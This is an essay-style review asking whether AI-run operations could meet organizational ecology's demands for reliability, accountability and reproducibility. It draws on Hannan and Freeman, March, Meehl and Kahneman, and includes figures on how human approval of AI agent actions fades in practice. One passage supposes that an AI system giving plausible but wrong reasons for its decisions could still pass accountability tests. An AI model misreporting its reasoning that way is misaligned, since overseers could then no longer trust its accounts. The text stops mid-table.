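# Would AI-Run Operations Be Reliable, Accountable and Reproducible Enough to Survive Organizational Selection?

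## What do reliability, accountability and reproducibility mean in organizational ecology?

Organizational ecology is a branch of sociology that studies whole populations of organizations, such as all the breweries or all the newspapers in a country. Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, describe the field as studying the diversity of organizations through the rates at which new organizations appear, existing ones die, and organizations change their form. Most other theories of organization explain the fit between a firm and its surroundings by adaptation, in which managers notice a change and redesign the firm. Ecologists put more weight on selection, the process by which some organizations or kinds of organization survive and spread while others die or fail to attract resources. For example, if every typewriter maker in a country closes and computer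 makers open, the population changes without any individual firm redesigning itself.

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman set out organizational ecology in 1977, starting from the premise that organizations find it hard to change. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (American Sociological Review, 1984), they tried to derive that premise. They defined structural inertia as slowness to reorganize relative to the speed at which the environment changes. A bank that needs three years to reorganize is inert if its market changes every year, but not if it changes every twenty. Hannan and Freeman were mainly concerned with the core of an organization: its stated goals, forms of authority, core technology and marketing strategy.

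Their argument, in paraphrase, runs as follows.

1. **Assumption 1.** In modern societies, selection favors kinds of organization that perform with high reliability and have high accountability.
2. **Assumption 2.** Reliability and accountability both require a highly reproducible structure.
3. **Assumption 3.** High reproducibility of structure generates strong pressures toward inertia.
4. **Theorem 1.** Selection in modern societies therefore favors organizations whose structures have high inertia.

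### Reliability

Hannan and Freeman define reliability by the variance of performance, including its timeliness, and explicitly not by its average level. Suppose one courier delivers four parcels in one day each and a fifth in eleven days, while another takes four days for every parcel. The first is faster on average (three days against four), but the second is more reliable because its delivery times have a variance of zero, compared with 16 for the first. A factory that stops whenever a part is missing would have good reason to choose the second and pay extra for it. Hannan and Freeman argue that, under uncertainty, members, investors and clients may value reliability more than efficiency, and may pay a high price to be certain that a product or service of a minimum quality will be available when they need it.

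The definition needs its mention of a minimum quality because, on variance alone, a courier that lost every parcel would be perfectly reliable, which is plainly not what Hannan and Freeman mean. They do not specify how high that minimum is. Variance also counts an occasional brilliant result against reliability as much as an equally large disappointment, which seems right for a supplier of blood tests but much less obviously right for a record label.

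The paper distinguishes cross-sectional from temporal reliability. Cross-sectional reliability means that outcomes drawn at random from a population of organizations vary less than outcomes drawn from a population of other producers, such as ad hoc groups that form for a single job. Temporal reliability means that the quality and timing of what organizations deliver fluctuate less from one occasion to the next. A population can have one kind of reliability without the other. Suppose that ten laboratories test blood samples and each always takes the same time, but one takes a day and another takes nine. Temporal reliability is then perfect and cross-sectional reliability poor. If all ten take two days this week and eight days next week, the reverse is true. The distinction will matter for AI because a language model shared by thousands of firms could make their output alike on any given day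 without making it steady from one day to the next.

Hannan and Freeman use both senses to compare organizations with looser groups. Assumption 1 also requires that organizations differ among themselves in reliability and accountability, and that selection removes those with less of either. Hannan and Freeman take this step quickly, and whether the histories of real populations support it is a separate, empirical question.

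### Accountability

An accountable organization can document how it used resources and reconstruct the decisions, rules and actions behind an outcome. Hannan and Freeman trace the demand for accountability to norms of procedural rationality, the expectation in modern societies that organizations follow proper procedures and can show that they did. An organization that appears to conform is more likely to win the endorsement of powerful actors such as courts, ministries and banks, and that endorsement helps it survive.

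Hannan and Freeman remark that accountable organizations do not necessarily have to tell their members or the public the truth about where resources went or how a debacle came about. They must be able to argue, without contradicting themselves, that appropriate rules and procedures existed. A hospital that answers a complaint about a patient's death with a protocol, a staffing rota and a signed checklist passes this test even if the staff signed the checklist the next morning, as long as nobody finds out. Accountability in this sense is weaker than what a lawyer or a moralist would mean by the word. An AI system would not obviously fail such a test merely because the reasons it gave for a decision were plausible but wrong.

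The people whose support the organization needs apply the tests. Potential members want assurance that they will not waste their time and commitment and, where membership means a job, that the organization manages careers in some rational way. Potential investors want similar assurance about their money. Citing the business historian Alfred Chandler, Hannan and Freeman say that public accountancy became a profession in the United States because British investors in American railroads wanted evidence of proper management. Clients judge whether they can count on the organization to deliver what it promises.

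This testing is especially intense while founders are building the organization and gathering its first resources, but it continues afterward. At any age, an organization that does unreliable work or fails to account for it can lose the commitment of its members and clients and its access to further resources. This is the mechanism behind Assumption 1. People who withhold their labor, money or custom can eliminate unreliable organizations without intending to.

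Hannan and Freeman expect demands for accountability to be most intense under four conditions:

- the organization makes symbolic or information-loaded products, such as education or branded goods;
- substantial risk exists, as in medical care;
- long-term relations between the organization and its employees or clients are typical;
- the organization's purposes are highly political.

Hannan and Freeman add that the pressure is generally strong elsewhere too, and growing, partly because people take more of their disputes to court. Language models mostly produce reports, advice, program code and correspondence, which are all loaded with information and so fit the first condition. Hannan and Freeman were thinking of schools and brands, so this extension is an inference, but a natural one. If it holds, the work that AI can most easily take over is also work that outsiders ask many questions about.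 A medical advice line run by AI would meet the first two conditions, and probably the third if patients kept coming back.

### Reproducibility and routines

Reproducibility is the capacity of an organization to have nearly the same structure and routines today as it had yesterday. Structure includes roles, lines of authority and channels of communication. Reliability depends on reproducibility because if nobody knows on Tuesday who approves a loan, a client can infer very little from Monday's turnaround time about how long approval will take. Accountability also depends on it, because anyone reconstructing a decision has to establish which rule applied and who held which role at the time.

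According to Hannan and Freeman, organizations reproduce their structure mainly through institutionalization, by which members come to take purposes and authority for granted, and through standardized routines. Members could in principle renegotiate the whole structure every day and arrive at the same one, but Hannan and Freeman think this is unlikely.

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed the idea of a routine in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). A routine is a repeatable pattern of activity that an organization can carry out without designing it again, such as the way a bank opens an account or a hospital ward hands over its patients at the end of a shift. Nelson and Winter treat an organization's stock of routines as its memory. Much of this knowledge is tacit, so no manual holds all of it, and people keep it by using it. Hannan and Freeman compare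 it to high-school Latin, which fades quickly without practice.

Nelson and Winter returned to the concept two decades later with Becker and Lazaric. *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change* (Becker, Lazaric et al., 2005) separates two aspects of a routine. One resembles a recipe and covers the inputs, the operations and perhaps the machinery. The other is how people divide, coordinate and manage the work. They also insist that a routine consists of what people actually do, which may differ a good deal from what management wants. Variation in output does not by itself mean that a routine has changed. A restaurant kitchen follows the same routines every evening, although the mix of dishes it cooks varies with what customers order.

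An operation can respond to many different situations and still be slow to change how it responds. An army, for example, seems to change structure readily because it works one way in peacetime and another in war. Hannan and Freeman argue that such an organization holds several sets of routines and switches between them in a fairly mechanical way, so both the routines and the rules for switching can be highly inert.

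### From reproducibility to inertia

Assumption 3 rests on the claim that whatever makes a structure easy to repeat also makes it hard to alter. In an institutionalized organization, members don't have to question its purposes and lines of authority every day, which makes collective action much easier. But once people value the organization for its own sake, a proposal to redesign it becomes a moral and political matter as well as a technical one, and opponents delay the change even when they lose. Nelson and Winter's account of routines gives a related reason. In their view, which Becker and colleagues restate, a working routine involves a truce between members whose interests conflict, so rewriting the routine seems to risk reopening the conflict.

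However, people also cause routines to drift. Becker and colleagues point out that those who carry out a routine can nearly always change it, and they may do so without instruction from above. A human routine can therefore be hard for management to change on purpose and still not stay exactly the same.

Theorem 1 follows from the three assumptions combined. In Hannan and Freeman's argument, inertia is a by-product of the reproducibility that reliable and accountable work requires. They do not claim that slowness itself helps an organization survive, and an organization that is slow to change but delivers erratically gains nothing from being slow. In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2004) later proved a related theorem, that the median level of inertia in a closed population rises over time.

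The argument also implies that death rates should fall as organizations get older, a pattern ecologists call the liability of newness. As Singh and Lumsden summarize it, reproducibility grows as members learn their roles and how to coordinate, and as outsiders come to accept the organization and build up exchange with it. An AI-run firm would start with a high risk of death like any other new firm, however long its supplier had been selling models.

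Assumption 3 is the link most open to doubt for AI. Software has no status to defend and no truce to keep, so an AI-run routine might be easy both to repeat and to replace. If so, selection could favor reliable and accountable operations without favoring inert ones.

### AI agents and degrees of autonomy

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to work toward a goal over several steps. Developers connect the model to tools such as a customer database, a payment system and an email account, and run it in a loop. The model produces an instruction for one of the tools, ordinary software carries it out, the result goes back to the model as new text, and the model produces the next instruction. Given a customer's complaint, an agent might look up the order, check it against the refund policy, issue a refund and send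 a reply.

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "AI agent" and note that even the leading developers stress different properties. OpenAI's definition stresses independence ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic's stresses the model's control over its own process and its use of tools.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and treats it as a choice they can make separately from capability. For example, a program whose only tool is a calculator has a great deal of autonomy if it runs unattended all day, while a very capable agent has little if it must consult someone before each action.

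Such scales are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. Feng and colleagues use five levels and name each after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Three broader degrees are enough for studying organizational selection, and the five roles fit them roughly as follows.

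| Degree | A refund request, as an example | Roles in the scale of Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice | The system suggests a refund; an employee decides and makes the payment | Operator |
| AI action with human approval | The agent prepares the payment; an employee confirms it before the money moves | Collaborator, consultant, and approver for actions that need a sign-off |
| Autonomous operation | The agent pays; an employee may read the log later | Observer, and approver for all other actions |

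Autonomous operation is work in which an AI system's output takes effect without a person approving it first. At the approver level, the agent stops only for a blocker or for consequential actions, so only part of its work is autonomous. Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI system, so an agent could consult its user at every step and still be operating autonomously, because no person had approved anything.

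Human approval can also weaken in practice. Anthropic analyzed sessions of Claude Code, its agent for writing software, and found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also examined millions of interactions. According to The Decoder's report on that study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent proceed with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

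Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users grant 97% of the permission requests they still see. This number is hard to interpret because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most of the requests probably concern safe, routine commands, which a careful reviewer would also approve. Anthropic nevertheless takes the figure as a sign that manual review can become a habit, and it has made a mode with less manual review the default on several of its plans. It reports that this mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, though it was testing its own product. All these figures concern Claude Code, so they may not carry over to fields such as lending or hospital administration. They do suggest that an operation can formally require human approval and still run almost autonomously.

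An AI-run operation is a business process, department or firm in which AI systems make most of the operating decisions, even if people do the physical work or hold the legal responsibility. To survive selection, it would have to be reliable, accountable and reproducible enough to compete for resources with operations run by people, whose own judgments vary and whose records have gaps. If a firm had hardly any employees, it would have few members to reassure, so investors and clients would do most of the testing for these qualities.

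## Does selection really favor reliable and accountable organizations?

Hannan and Freeman's theorem about inertia depends on Assumption 1, that selection favors organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. They supported this assumption with an argument about what clients, investors and members want, but did not measure it. Measuring it is hard because researchers can often learn from old directories when each brewery in a country opened and closed, but almost never how much its deliveries varied from week to week. Organizational ecologists have therefore mostly tested consequences of the theory, such as the prediction that death rates fall as organizations age.

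Falling death rates are weak evidence for the premise because they can occur even when no firm becomes more reliable. Suppose half of all new firms have a 20% chance of dying in any year, the other half have a 5% chance, and these chances never change. In the first year, 12.5% of the firms die. After ten years, the yearly death rate among the survivors is about 7%, because most of the fragile firms have already died. A researcher who saw only the totals might conclude that the firms had learned their routines.

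### Formal reconstructions of the argument

We can examine the premise by working out how much of the theory depends on it. In *A Logical Approach to Formalizing Organizational Ecology*, Péli, Bruggeman and colleagues (1994) translated the inertia theory into first-order logic, a formal language built from terms such as "all", "some", "not" and "if". They did this because inconsistencies are hard to detect in a theory written in English. They then examined the translated theory's logical properties and derived new theorems about inertia from it.

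The word "favors" is ambiguous. It could mean that the organizations that survive are reliable and accountable, in which case Theorem 1 follows directly, because Assumptions 2 and 3 make such organizations inert. It could also mean that reliable and accountable organizations are more likely to survive than others, and then the theorem doesn't follow. In a population of 100 organizations, for example, 20 might be reliable and accountable, and therefore inert. Another 70 might do erratic work and be inert for other reasons, such as internal politics, and the last ten might be erratic but flexible. If 90% of the first group survive, 30% of the second and 50% of the third, selection favors reliability but not inertia, because only 43% of all the inert organizations survive, against 50% of the flexible ones.

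Péli, Pólos and Hannan (2000) objected in *Back to inertia* that part of the 1994 reconstruction did not reflect the substance of Hannan and Freeman's argument. They proposed two formalizations that both derive the inertia theorem from much weaker premises. More real populations can satisfy these premises, so the theorem can apply more widely than the 1994 reconstruction suggested.

The two formalizations differ over how inertia accumulates, and Hannan and Freeman's text is compatible with either. Péli, Pólos and Hannan reached contrary conclusions about how death rates change with age when they made modest additions to the premises. A study of organizations' ages and deaths therefore tests the theory together with any premises the researcher has added.

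Pólos and Hannan found a further mismatch between logic and sociology. In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. Sociologists, however, reason from partial knowledge and withdraw conclusions when they learn more. For example, they might expect a new firm to be at high risk of failure, then drop that expectation when they learn it has enough money to last ten years. Pólos and Hannan built a logic that allows for this, and later work on inertia treats its causal claims as rules with exceptions. If Assumption 1 is read as such a rule, one erratic film studio that has survived for a century does not refute it, but it also becomes harder to say how many such studios would.

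A valid proof guarantees its conclusion only if its premises are true, so none of this work can establish that clients and investors eliminate unreliable organizations.

### Selection for inertia without reliability

Hannan later reached the inertia theorem in a different way. *Cascading Organizational Change* (Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, 2003) builds the theory around the cost of reorganizing. It treats an organization's architecture, meaning its formal structure, as a set of rules that its units must satisfy. Suppose a retailer's head office orders every region to manage its business by product instead of by shop. The regions now violate the new rule. Each looks for a simple adjustment that removes the violation, and stops when it finds one. But the adjustment may cause the shops below it to violate another rule, in which case they have to change too, and the original order has set off a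 cascade of changes.

Their historical example is General Motors, which adopted a plan for decentralization in 1920 and then changed its product policy, coordination and finance. Alfred Sloan, who later headed the company, recalled that nobody could have deduced the eventual arrangements from the plan.

How long a cascade lasts depends on intricacy and viscosity. Intricacy is the strength and complexity of the connections between units, and viscosity is the time a unit typically takes to comply with a new rule. A unit misses more opportunities than usual while it reorganizes, so the organization gathers fewer resources and becomes more likely to die. Suppose each unit gets two opportunities a month and misses 10% of them normally but 40% while reorganizing. A change that disrupts five units for three months each makes the organization miss nine more opportunities than it otherwise would.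 If the cascade reaches ten units, or if each unit needs six months, that number doubles to 18.

Managers who foresaw these costs could avoid the worst changes. *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited II*, the second paper in the series, identifies two limits on their foresight. The first is complexity, which can exceed what managers are able to calculate. The second is opacity, which arises when an organization contains enclaves and the people who start a change cannot see how its units connect. Both lead managers to underestimate how long a reorganization will take, and so to begin changes that harm the organization.

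*Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited III* (Hannan, Polos and Carroll, 2002) defines inertia as persistent resistance to changing architectural features. Selection follows because organizations with less inertia begin more changes, go through more cascades and die sooner. If 50 firms never reorganize and die at 5% a year, and 50 others reorganize constantly and die at 10%, about 30 of the inert firms and about 17 of the others remain after ten years. The inert share has risen from 50% to 63% although no firm has changed its habits. This selection is stronger when managers have less foresight. The published version, *The evolution of inertia* (2004), proves that it increases with intricacy and opacity and decreases with cultural asperity, which is how tightly an organization's culture restricts its structures. The result requires a closed population, meaning that no new firms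 enter, so an industry with a steady supply of flexible newcomers need not become more inert.

Reliability is almost absent from this version of the theory. The notation in *Cascading Organizational Change* has symbols for missed opportunities, resources and the risk of death, but none for reliability or accountability. A late delivery could count as a missed opportunity, which would bring reliability back in, but the derivation does not need it. Selection could therefore favor inert organizations even if no client cared about variance. Researchers have tested whether reorganization raises failure rates since at least 1991, when Kelly and Amburgey published *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, and Hannan and colleagues judge that the research generally supports the theory. This evidence supports the claim that change endangers organizations, but leaves open whether anyone rewards steady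 performance.

### Contests that reward variance

A reliable organization has fewer very good results as well as fewer very bad ones. In *Exploration and exploitation*, the organization theorist James March (1991) works out when this is a disadvantage. He treats an organization's performance on a given occasion as a random draw from a distribution with a certain mean and variance, and asks how likely the organization is to finish first. If N + 1 competitors are identical, each has a 1/(N + 1) chance of finishing first. An organization whose mean or variance differs from the others' has an advantage if its chance is higher than that.

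If performance is normally distributed, a competitor with a higher mean than its only rival has a better-than-even chance of winning, whatever the variances. With more rivals, higher variance also helps, and enough of it makes up for a lower mean. March estimated how much is enough by simulation, with 5,000 runs for each estimate. Variance matters more as the number of competitors grows, because someone among a thousand rivals will perform exceptionally well, and only another exceptional performance can beat that. As the number of competitors approaches infinity, the mean becomes irrelevant.

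Variance hurts an organization that is trying to avoid finishing last, and it hurts more as the number of competitors grows. Assumption 1 therefore depends on what kind of contest organizations are in.

Whether selection favors the more reliable of two firms can depend on the score they need, as a hypothetical example shows. Both firms' yearly performance is normally distributed, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5 for Firm A, and a mean of 95 and a standard deviation of 20 for Firm B. If a firm needs a score above 80 to survive, A fails about three times in 100,000, because the threshold is four standard deviations below its mean. The threshold is only three quarters of a standard deviation below B's mean, so B fails about 23% of the time. If only scores above 115 win, A succeeds about 0.1% of the time and B about 16%, so B wins more than a hundred times as often despite being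 less reliable and worse on average.

The reversal occurs at a threshold of about 101.7, only slightly above A's average. If the market's threshold is higher than that, B, the erratic firm, is more likely than A to clear it.

An ecologist could answer that March's contest happens once, whereas organizations have to survive year after year. Suppose both thresholds apply: a firm dies if it scores below 80 and wins a permanent position if it scores above 115, with each year's score independent of the last. About 41% of firms like B win before they die. A firm like A almost never dies, but it would take more than 700 years on average to win. Repeating the contest helps the ecologist's case, since most firms like B are eventually eliminated. But if the winners take most of the customers, the industry will later be led by firms that were once erratic.

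Reliability helps a firm survive only if its average performance is already above the minimum, and can otherwise lower its chances. A firm with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 5 meets a minimum of 80 only 16% of the time. With a standard deviation of 20, it would meet that minimum 40% of the time.

March adds that organizations have some control over how much their results vary. When firms compete for first place, weaker ones have a reason to take risks, and this puts pressure on stronger rivals to do the same. He also gives examples of knowledge that makes results less variable without raising the average much. He suggests that more data and more detailed analysis probably improve the reliability of decisions faster than their quality. A firm that invests in them becomes less likely to finish last, and perhaps less likely to finish first.

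### Strong cultures in calm and volatile industries

In *The Strength of Corporate Culture and the Reliability of Firm Performance* (2002), the sociologist Jesper Sørensen used data on real companies to examine whether firms with strong cultures, in which people widely share and firmly hold the same norms and values, perform more reliably. Agreement on how to do things ought to make behavior more consistent, and Hannan and Freeman expected institutionalized organizations to be reliable for a similar reason.

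Sørensen measured culture using a survey by John Kotter and James Heskett, who had asked executives in 22 American industries to rate the strength of their competitors' cultures. He matched the ratings to the firms' financial results and modeled both the average level of those results and how much they varied. Firms with strong cultures performed more reliably in relatively stable industries, but this advantage disappeared in volatile ones.

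His explanation draws on March's distinction between exploitation, refining what an organization already does, and exploration, searching for something different. A strong culture helps people make small improvements within a shared view of the business. When conditions shift, their agreement makes it harder to notice that the view is wrong. A reproducible way of working yields reliable results only while circumstances resemble those in which the organization developed it. If a seaside hotel repeats last summer's staffing plan exactly, its results will still be erratic if the airline that brings its guests goes bankrupt.

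Sørensen's study is a limited test of Assumption 1. The firms were large and established, and he studied how their profits varied, not whether they survived. Rivals rated the strength of each firm's culture, and they may have been inclined to see a strong culture wherever they saw steady profits. He tested a source of reliability, and the result concerns Assumption 2 at least as much as Assumption 1.

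Research by Ronald Burt, as summarized by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, also found that the effect of a strong culture depends on the industry, but it divided industries differently. Strong-culture firms performed more erratically in industries where competition is less intense, such as pharmaceuticals, retail and personal care, and more stably in others. Burt counted performance as stable when a company's share price rose and fell with the market from day to day. This differs considerably from Hannan and Freeman's definition, because a company whose price followed a crashing market would count as stable. The two studies agree only that a strong culture does not make performance steadier in every industry.

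### The appearance of accountability

Accountability faces a different objection. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organizations adopt structures their society regards as rational, such as personnel departments, planning units and safety programs. Adopting them gives an organization legitimacy, which brings resources and improves its chances of survival, whether or not the structures improve the work.

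Official structure often conflicts with practical work, and Meyer and Rowan describe how organizations cope by decoupling the two. The structure stays in place for outsiders, while employees do the work as the situation requires. Managers avoid close inspection because it would expose the gap, and everyone involved assumes good faith. Schools, a standard case, keep careful records of teachers' credentials and pupils' grade levels but inspect very little of what happens in the classroom.

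If Meyer and Rowan are right, the reliability and accountability in Assumption 1 don't always occur together. An organization can have excellent accountability on paper but erratic results, and it may survive because of the paperwork. Singh, Tucker and House reported evidence consistent with this in *Organizational Legitimacy and the Liability of Newness* (1986), a study of voluntary social service organizations in Toronto. Organizations that obtained a listing in the community directory or a charitable registration number had lower death rates, though neither credential tells a client much about whether the service is reliable. But better-run organizations may also have obtained these credentials sooner.

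Ecologists can reply that Hannan and Freeman drew on Meyer and Rowan when they wrote the premise, and that they defined accountability without requiring an organization's account to be true. Selection for the appearance of accountability is therefore close to what Assumption 1 predicts.

This reply defends Assumption 1 by weakening Assumption 2, since accountability would require only that an organization's paperwork be reproducible. If outsiders read only the minutes of a factory's safety committee, for example, the factory has to produce the same kind of minutes every month but can run the shop floor differently each time.

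How far an organization can let its practice differ from its paperwork depends on who checks and when. A donor may read only the annual report, while the opposing side in a lawsuit may obtain the emails, interview the staff and compare what they did with what the manual required. Decoupling should therefore work best where outsiders trust the organization and rarely suffer a visible loss, and worst after an accident. Hannan and Freeman expected intense demands for accountability in both kinds of case: in education, which Meyer and Rowan treat as a typical setting for decoupling, and in medical care.

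### Weak and slow selection

Even if clients prefer reliable organizations, selection may act too weakly to matter. Suppose an industry starts with equal numbers of reliable and unreliable firms, and no new firms enter. If 4% of the reliable firms and 5% of the unreliable ones die each year, the reliable share rises only from 50% to 55% after 20 years, and takes about 210 years to reach 90%. If the unreliable firms died at 10% a year, the reliable share would be 78% after 20 years. So the premise requires unreliable firms to die at a considerably higher rate than reliable ones.

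Some organizations hardly face selection. Marshall Meyer and Lynne Zucker's *Permanently Failing Organizations* (1989) describes how poor performers last for decades because people other than the owners depend on them. Employees want to keep their jobs, townspeople want to keep the factory, and local politicians want both groups' votes.

Selection can also remove the wrong firms. *Myopia of Selection* starts from the observation that an organization may have a stable trait, such as a routine or a way of searching for new products, while its performance varies, so the firm that does best this year may not do so next year. Clients and investors react to the performance they can see, so they may eliminate a firm with a good routine in a bad year. This is a particular problem for reliability, because nobody can judge how much a firm's results vary from a single result. In any one year, the erratic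 firm B from the earlier example outperforms the steady firm A about 40% of the time, so a client who compared them on one year's results would often choose B and think the choice was prudent.

Ecologists can answer some of this. They count a firm's loss of resources to rivals as selection, even if the firm shrinks for 30 years without closing. Outsiders also test new organizations hardest, so many unreliable ventures may disappear before anyone records them. Studies of established firms would then miss much of the selection. This is plausible, but it makes the premise harder to refute, because there is no data on the ventures that would prove it.

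Reliable organizations can also become common without selection, because unreliable ones can improve. Peli (2009), in *Fit by Founding, Fit by Adaptation*, contrasts inertia theory, in which new organizations make a population fit its environment, with Red Queen theory, in which existing organizations adapt. He found that some of the theories' conclusions contradict each other, and reconciled them by refining the concepts of environmental change and adaptation used in each. If most airlines today are punctual, some unpunctual ones may have bought better scheduling systems rather than gone out of business.

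### Conditions under which the premise holds

Assumption 1 is too broad as a claim about all organizations in modern societies. It is credible where most of the following conditions hold:

- Survival depends on staying above a minimum standard, and the organization's average is comfortably above it. A laboratory that tests blood needs every result to be good enough, and gains little from one result of exceptional brilliance.
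- Clients deal with the organization often enough to notice variation, and can leave. Passengers soon learn which bus is late. The members of a pension fund may not discover erratic management until they retire.
- Nobody keeps failing organizations alive, whether through subsidies, legal monopoly or local loyalty.
- Differences in reliability last longer than it takes clients and investors to detect them and act.
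- Conditions are stable enough that repeating a routine also repeats its results.
- The people who judge accountability can compare the records with the work, and have a reason to do so.

A payroll bureau meets nearly all of these conditions. Its clients notice a late payment the same day, can switch to a competitor, and would not pay extra for salaries that sometimes arrived a week early. A film studio choosing scripts meets few of them, because a few successes can cover the losses from many failures. But the studio also runs a payroll, and a drug company that takes risks in research must still manufacture its drugs reliably. The premise therefore applies better to particular operations than to whole firms or industries.

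## How consistent are the human decisions that AI would replace?

The reliability of an AI-run operation matters mainly relative to that of the human operation it would replace. A payroll bureau sets a high standard because its clerks apply fixed rules to every case. But when work depends on judgment, such as pricing an unusual insurance policy, reading a biopsy or deciding whether to release a defendant, people disagree with each other and with their own earlier answers much more than their employers tend to assume.

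Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case, whether by different people or by one person at different times. It is only part of what Hannan and Freeman meant by unreliability, because an organization's results also vary with its cases. But if a client's quote depends on which employee opens the file, the client experiences variation unrelated to the case.

### Clinical and actuarial judgment

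In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts or formulas predict better from the same information. In clinical judgment, a person considers the facts and forms an overall impression. In actuarial judgment, also called mechanical, a formula or table combines the facts in a fixed way. For example, a parole board could discuss a prisoner's file, or a clerk could add up points for age and previous convictions and look up the total in a table. In nearly all of the about 20 comparisons Meehl found, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

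These studies compare ways of combining information, but people may still have to collect it. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, include interviewers' ratings among the data that either a person or a formula can combine. A formula for predicting suicide might therefore depend on a nurse noticing that a patient is agitated.

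By 1989, there were nearly 100 comparisons, and Dawes, Faust and Meehl reached the same conclusion in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* as Meehl had earlier. They wrote that a fair comparison must give both methods the same data and test the formula on cases that were not used to build it. They also pointed out that a formula always gives the same result for the same facts, while fatigue or a recent experience can change an expert's judgment.

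*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behavior. Mechanical prediction, which uses a formula or fixed rule, was about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians' judgment. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In roughly half, the two were about equal. The average advantage is modest, but equal accuracy is enough to favor the formula if it costs less than the expert.

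### Models of judges

Formulas might outperform human judges because they weigh the facts better or because they weigh them the same way every time. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, examined the second reason using data that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. The psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, seeing only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Goldberg measured accuracy against the patients' actual diagnoses, psychotic or neurotic.

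Goldberg fitted a linear regression to each psychologist's ratings, finding the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced them. The regression used the ratings but not the diagnoses, so each model captured only how that psychologist weighted the scores. Even so, 86% of the models predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of .28 with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the typical model's had .31. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models still predicted better than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

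A model of a psychologist's ratings can be more accurate than the psychologist because each rating combines a strategy with a random deviation, which might come from boredom, illness or an interruption. The deviation carries no information about the patient, so it makes the ratings less accurate. In the standard theory of measurement, the ratings' correlation with the truth equals the strategy's own correlation with the truth multiplied by the square root of the correlation between the psychologist's repeated ratings. If the strategy alone would correlate .40 with the truth and the repeated ratings correlate .64 with each other, the psychologist's ratings correlate .40 × √.64 = .32 with the truth. A model that captured the strategy perfectly would reach .40.

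However, a weighted sum also loses any valid insight that isn't a weighted sum, such as knowing that a high score on one scale matters only when another is low. Goldberg's equation for the model's advantage, A, subtracts this loss from the gain in consistency:

A = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

- Rₛ is how well a weighted sum reproduces the judge's ratings.
- Rₑ is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses.
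- G is the correlation between the judge's weighted sum and the best one.
- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained, in the ratings and in the diagnoses.

With the average values for all 861 patients, the gain is about .07 and the loss about .05. The psychologists had some insight that the models lacked, but their inconsistency reduced their accuracy slightly more than that insight improved it.

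Goldberg also tested a simple formula that added and subtracted five of the scores. Its correlation with the diagnoses was .44, so most of the typical psychologist's shortfall against the formula remained after the model had removed the inconsistency. Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings gave a correlation of .35, better than the typical model's. Averaging also cancels random deviations, and it keeps the shared insight that a weighted sum discards.

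### Bias, noise and the insurance audit

In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish noise from bias, which is the average error. If noise is the standard deviation of the errors, the two combine in a simple identity:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

If an insurer should pay $10,000 on a claim and three adjusters independently assess it at $9,000, $12,000 and $15,000, their errors are −$1,000, $2,000 and $5,000. Their average, the bias, is $2,000. The mean squared error is 10 million, the sum of the squared bias (4 million) and the squared noise (6 million). If all three adjusters had said $12,000, the mean squared error would have been 60% lower, but the insurer would still have overpaid by $2,000 on average.

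The identity also shows that a perfectly consistent system can be worse than a noisy one. A formula that always assessed this claim at $14,000 would have no noise, but its mean squared error would be 16 million. Consistency alone is therefore a poor reason to replace the adjusters.

An organization can measure noise without knowing the right answer, by giving the same cases to several employees. The article *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes such audits at two financial firms. Managers wrote realistic case files, and professionals spent about half a day setting a dollar amount for each of two to four cases. Nobody told them that the study concerned reliability. For each pair of employees, the researchers divided the difference between the two amounts by the average of the two. Executives had expected differences of 5% to 10%, but the average difference was 48% among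 about 70 professionals at one firm and 60% among about 50 at the other. Experience did not seem to help, since the figures were 46% and 62% among people with at least five years in the job.

The book's best-known figures come from an audit of an insurance company, where the median difference between two underwriters pricing the same policy was 55%. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* gives the example of one underwriter setting an annual premium of $9,500 and another setting $16,700. The article and the book may draw on overlapping audits, so they should not count as fully independent evidence.

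The table compares the insurance figures with variation in other work. The insurance figures are from strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the sentencing figure is from Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, and the other two are from the 2016 article.

| Judgment | Who judged the same case | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance premium | Two underwriters | Median difference of 55% |
| Insurance payout | Two claims adjusters | Median difference of 43% |
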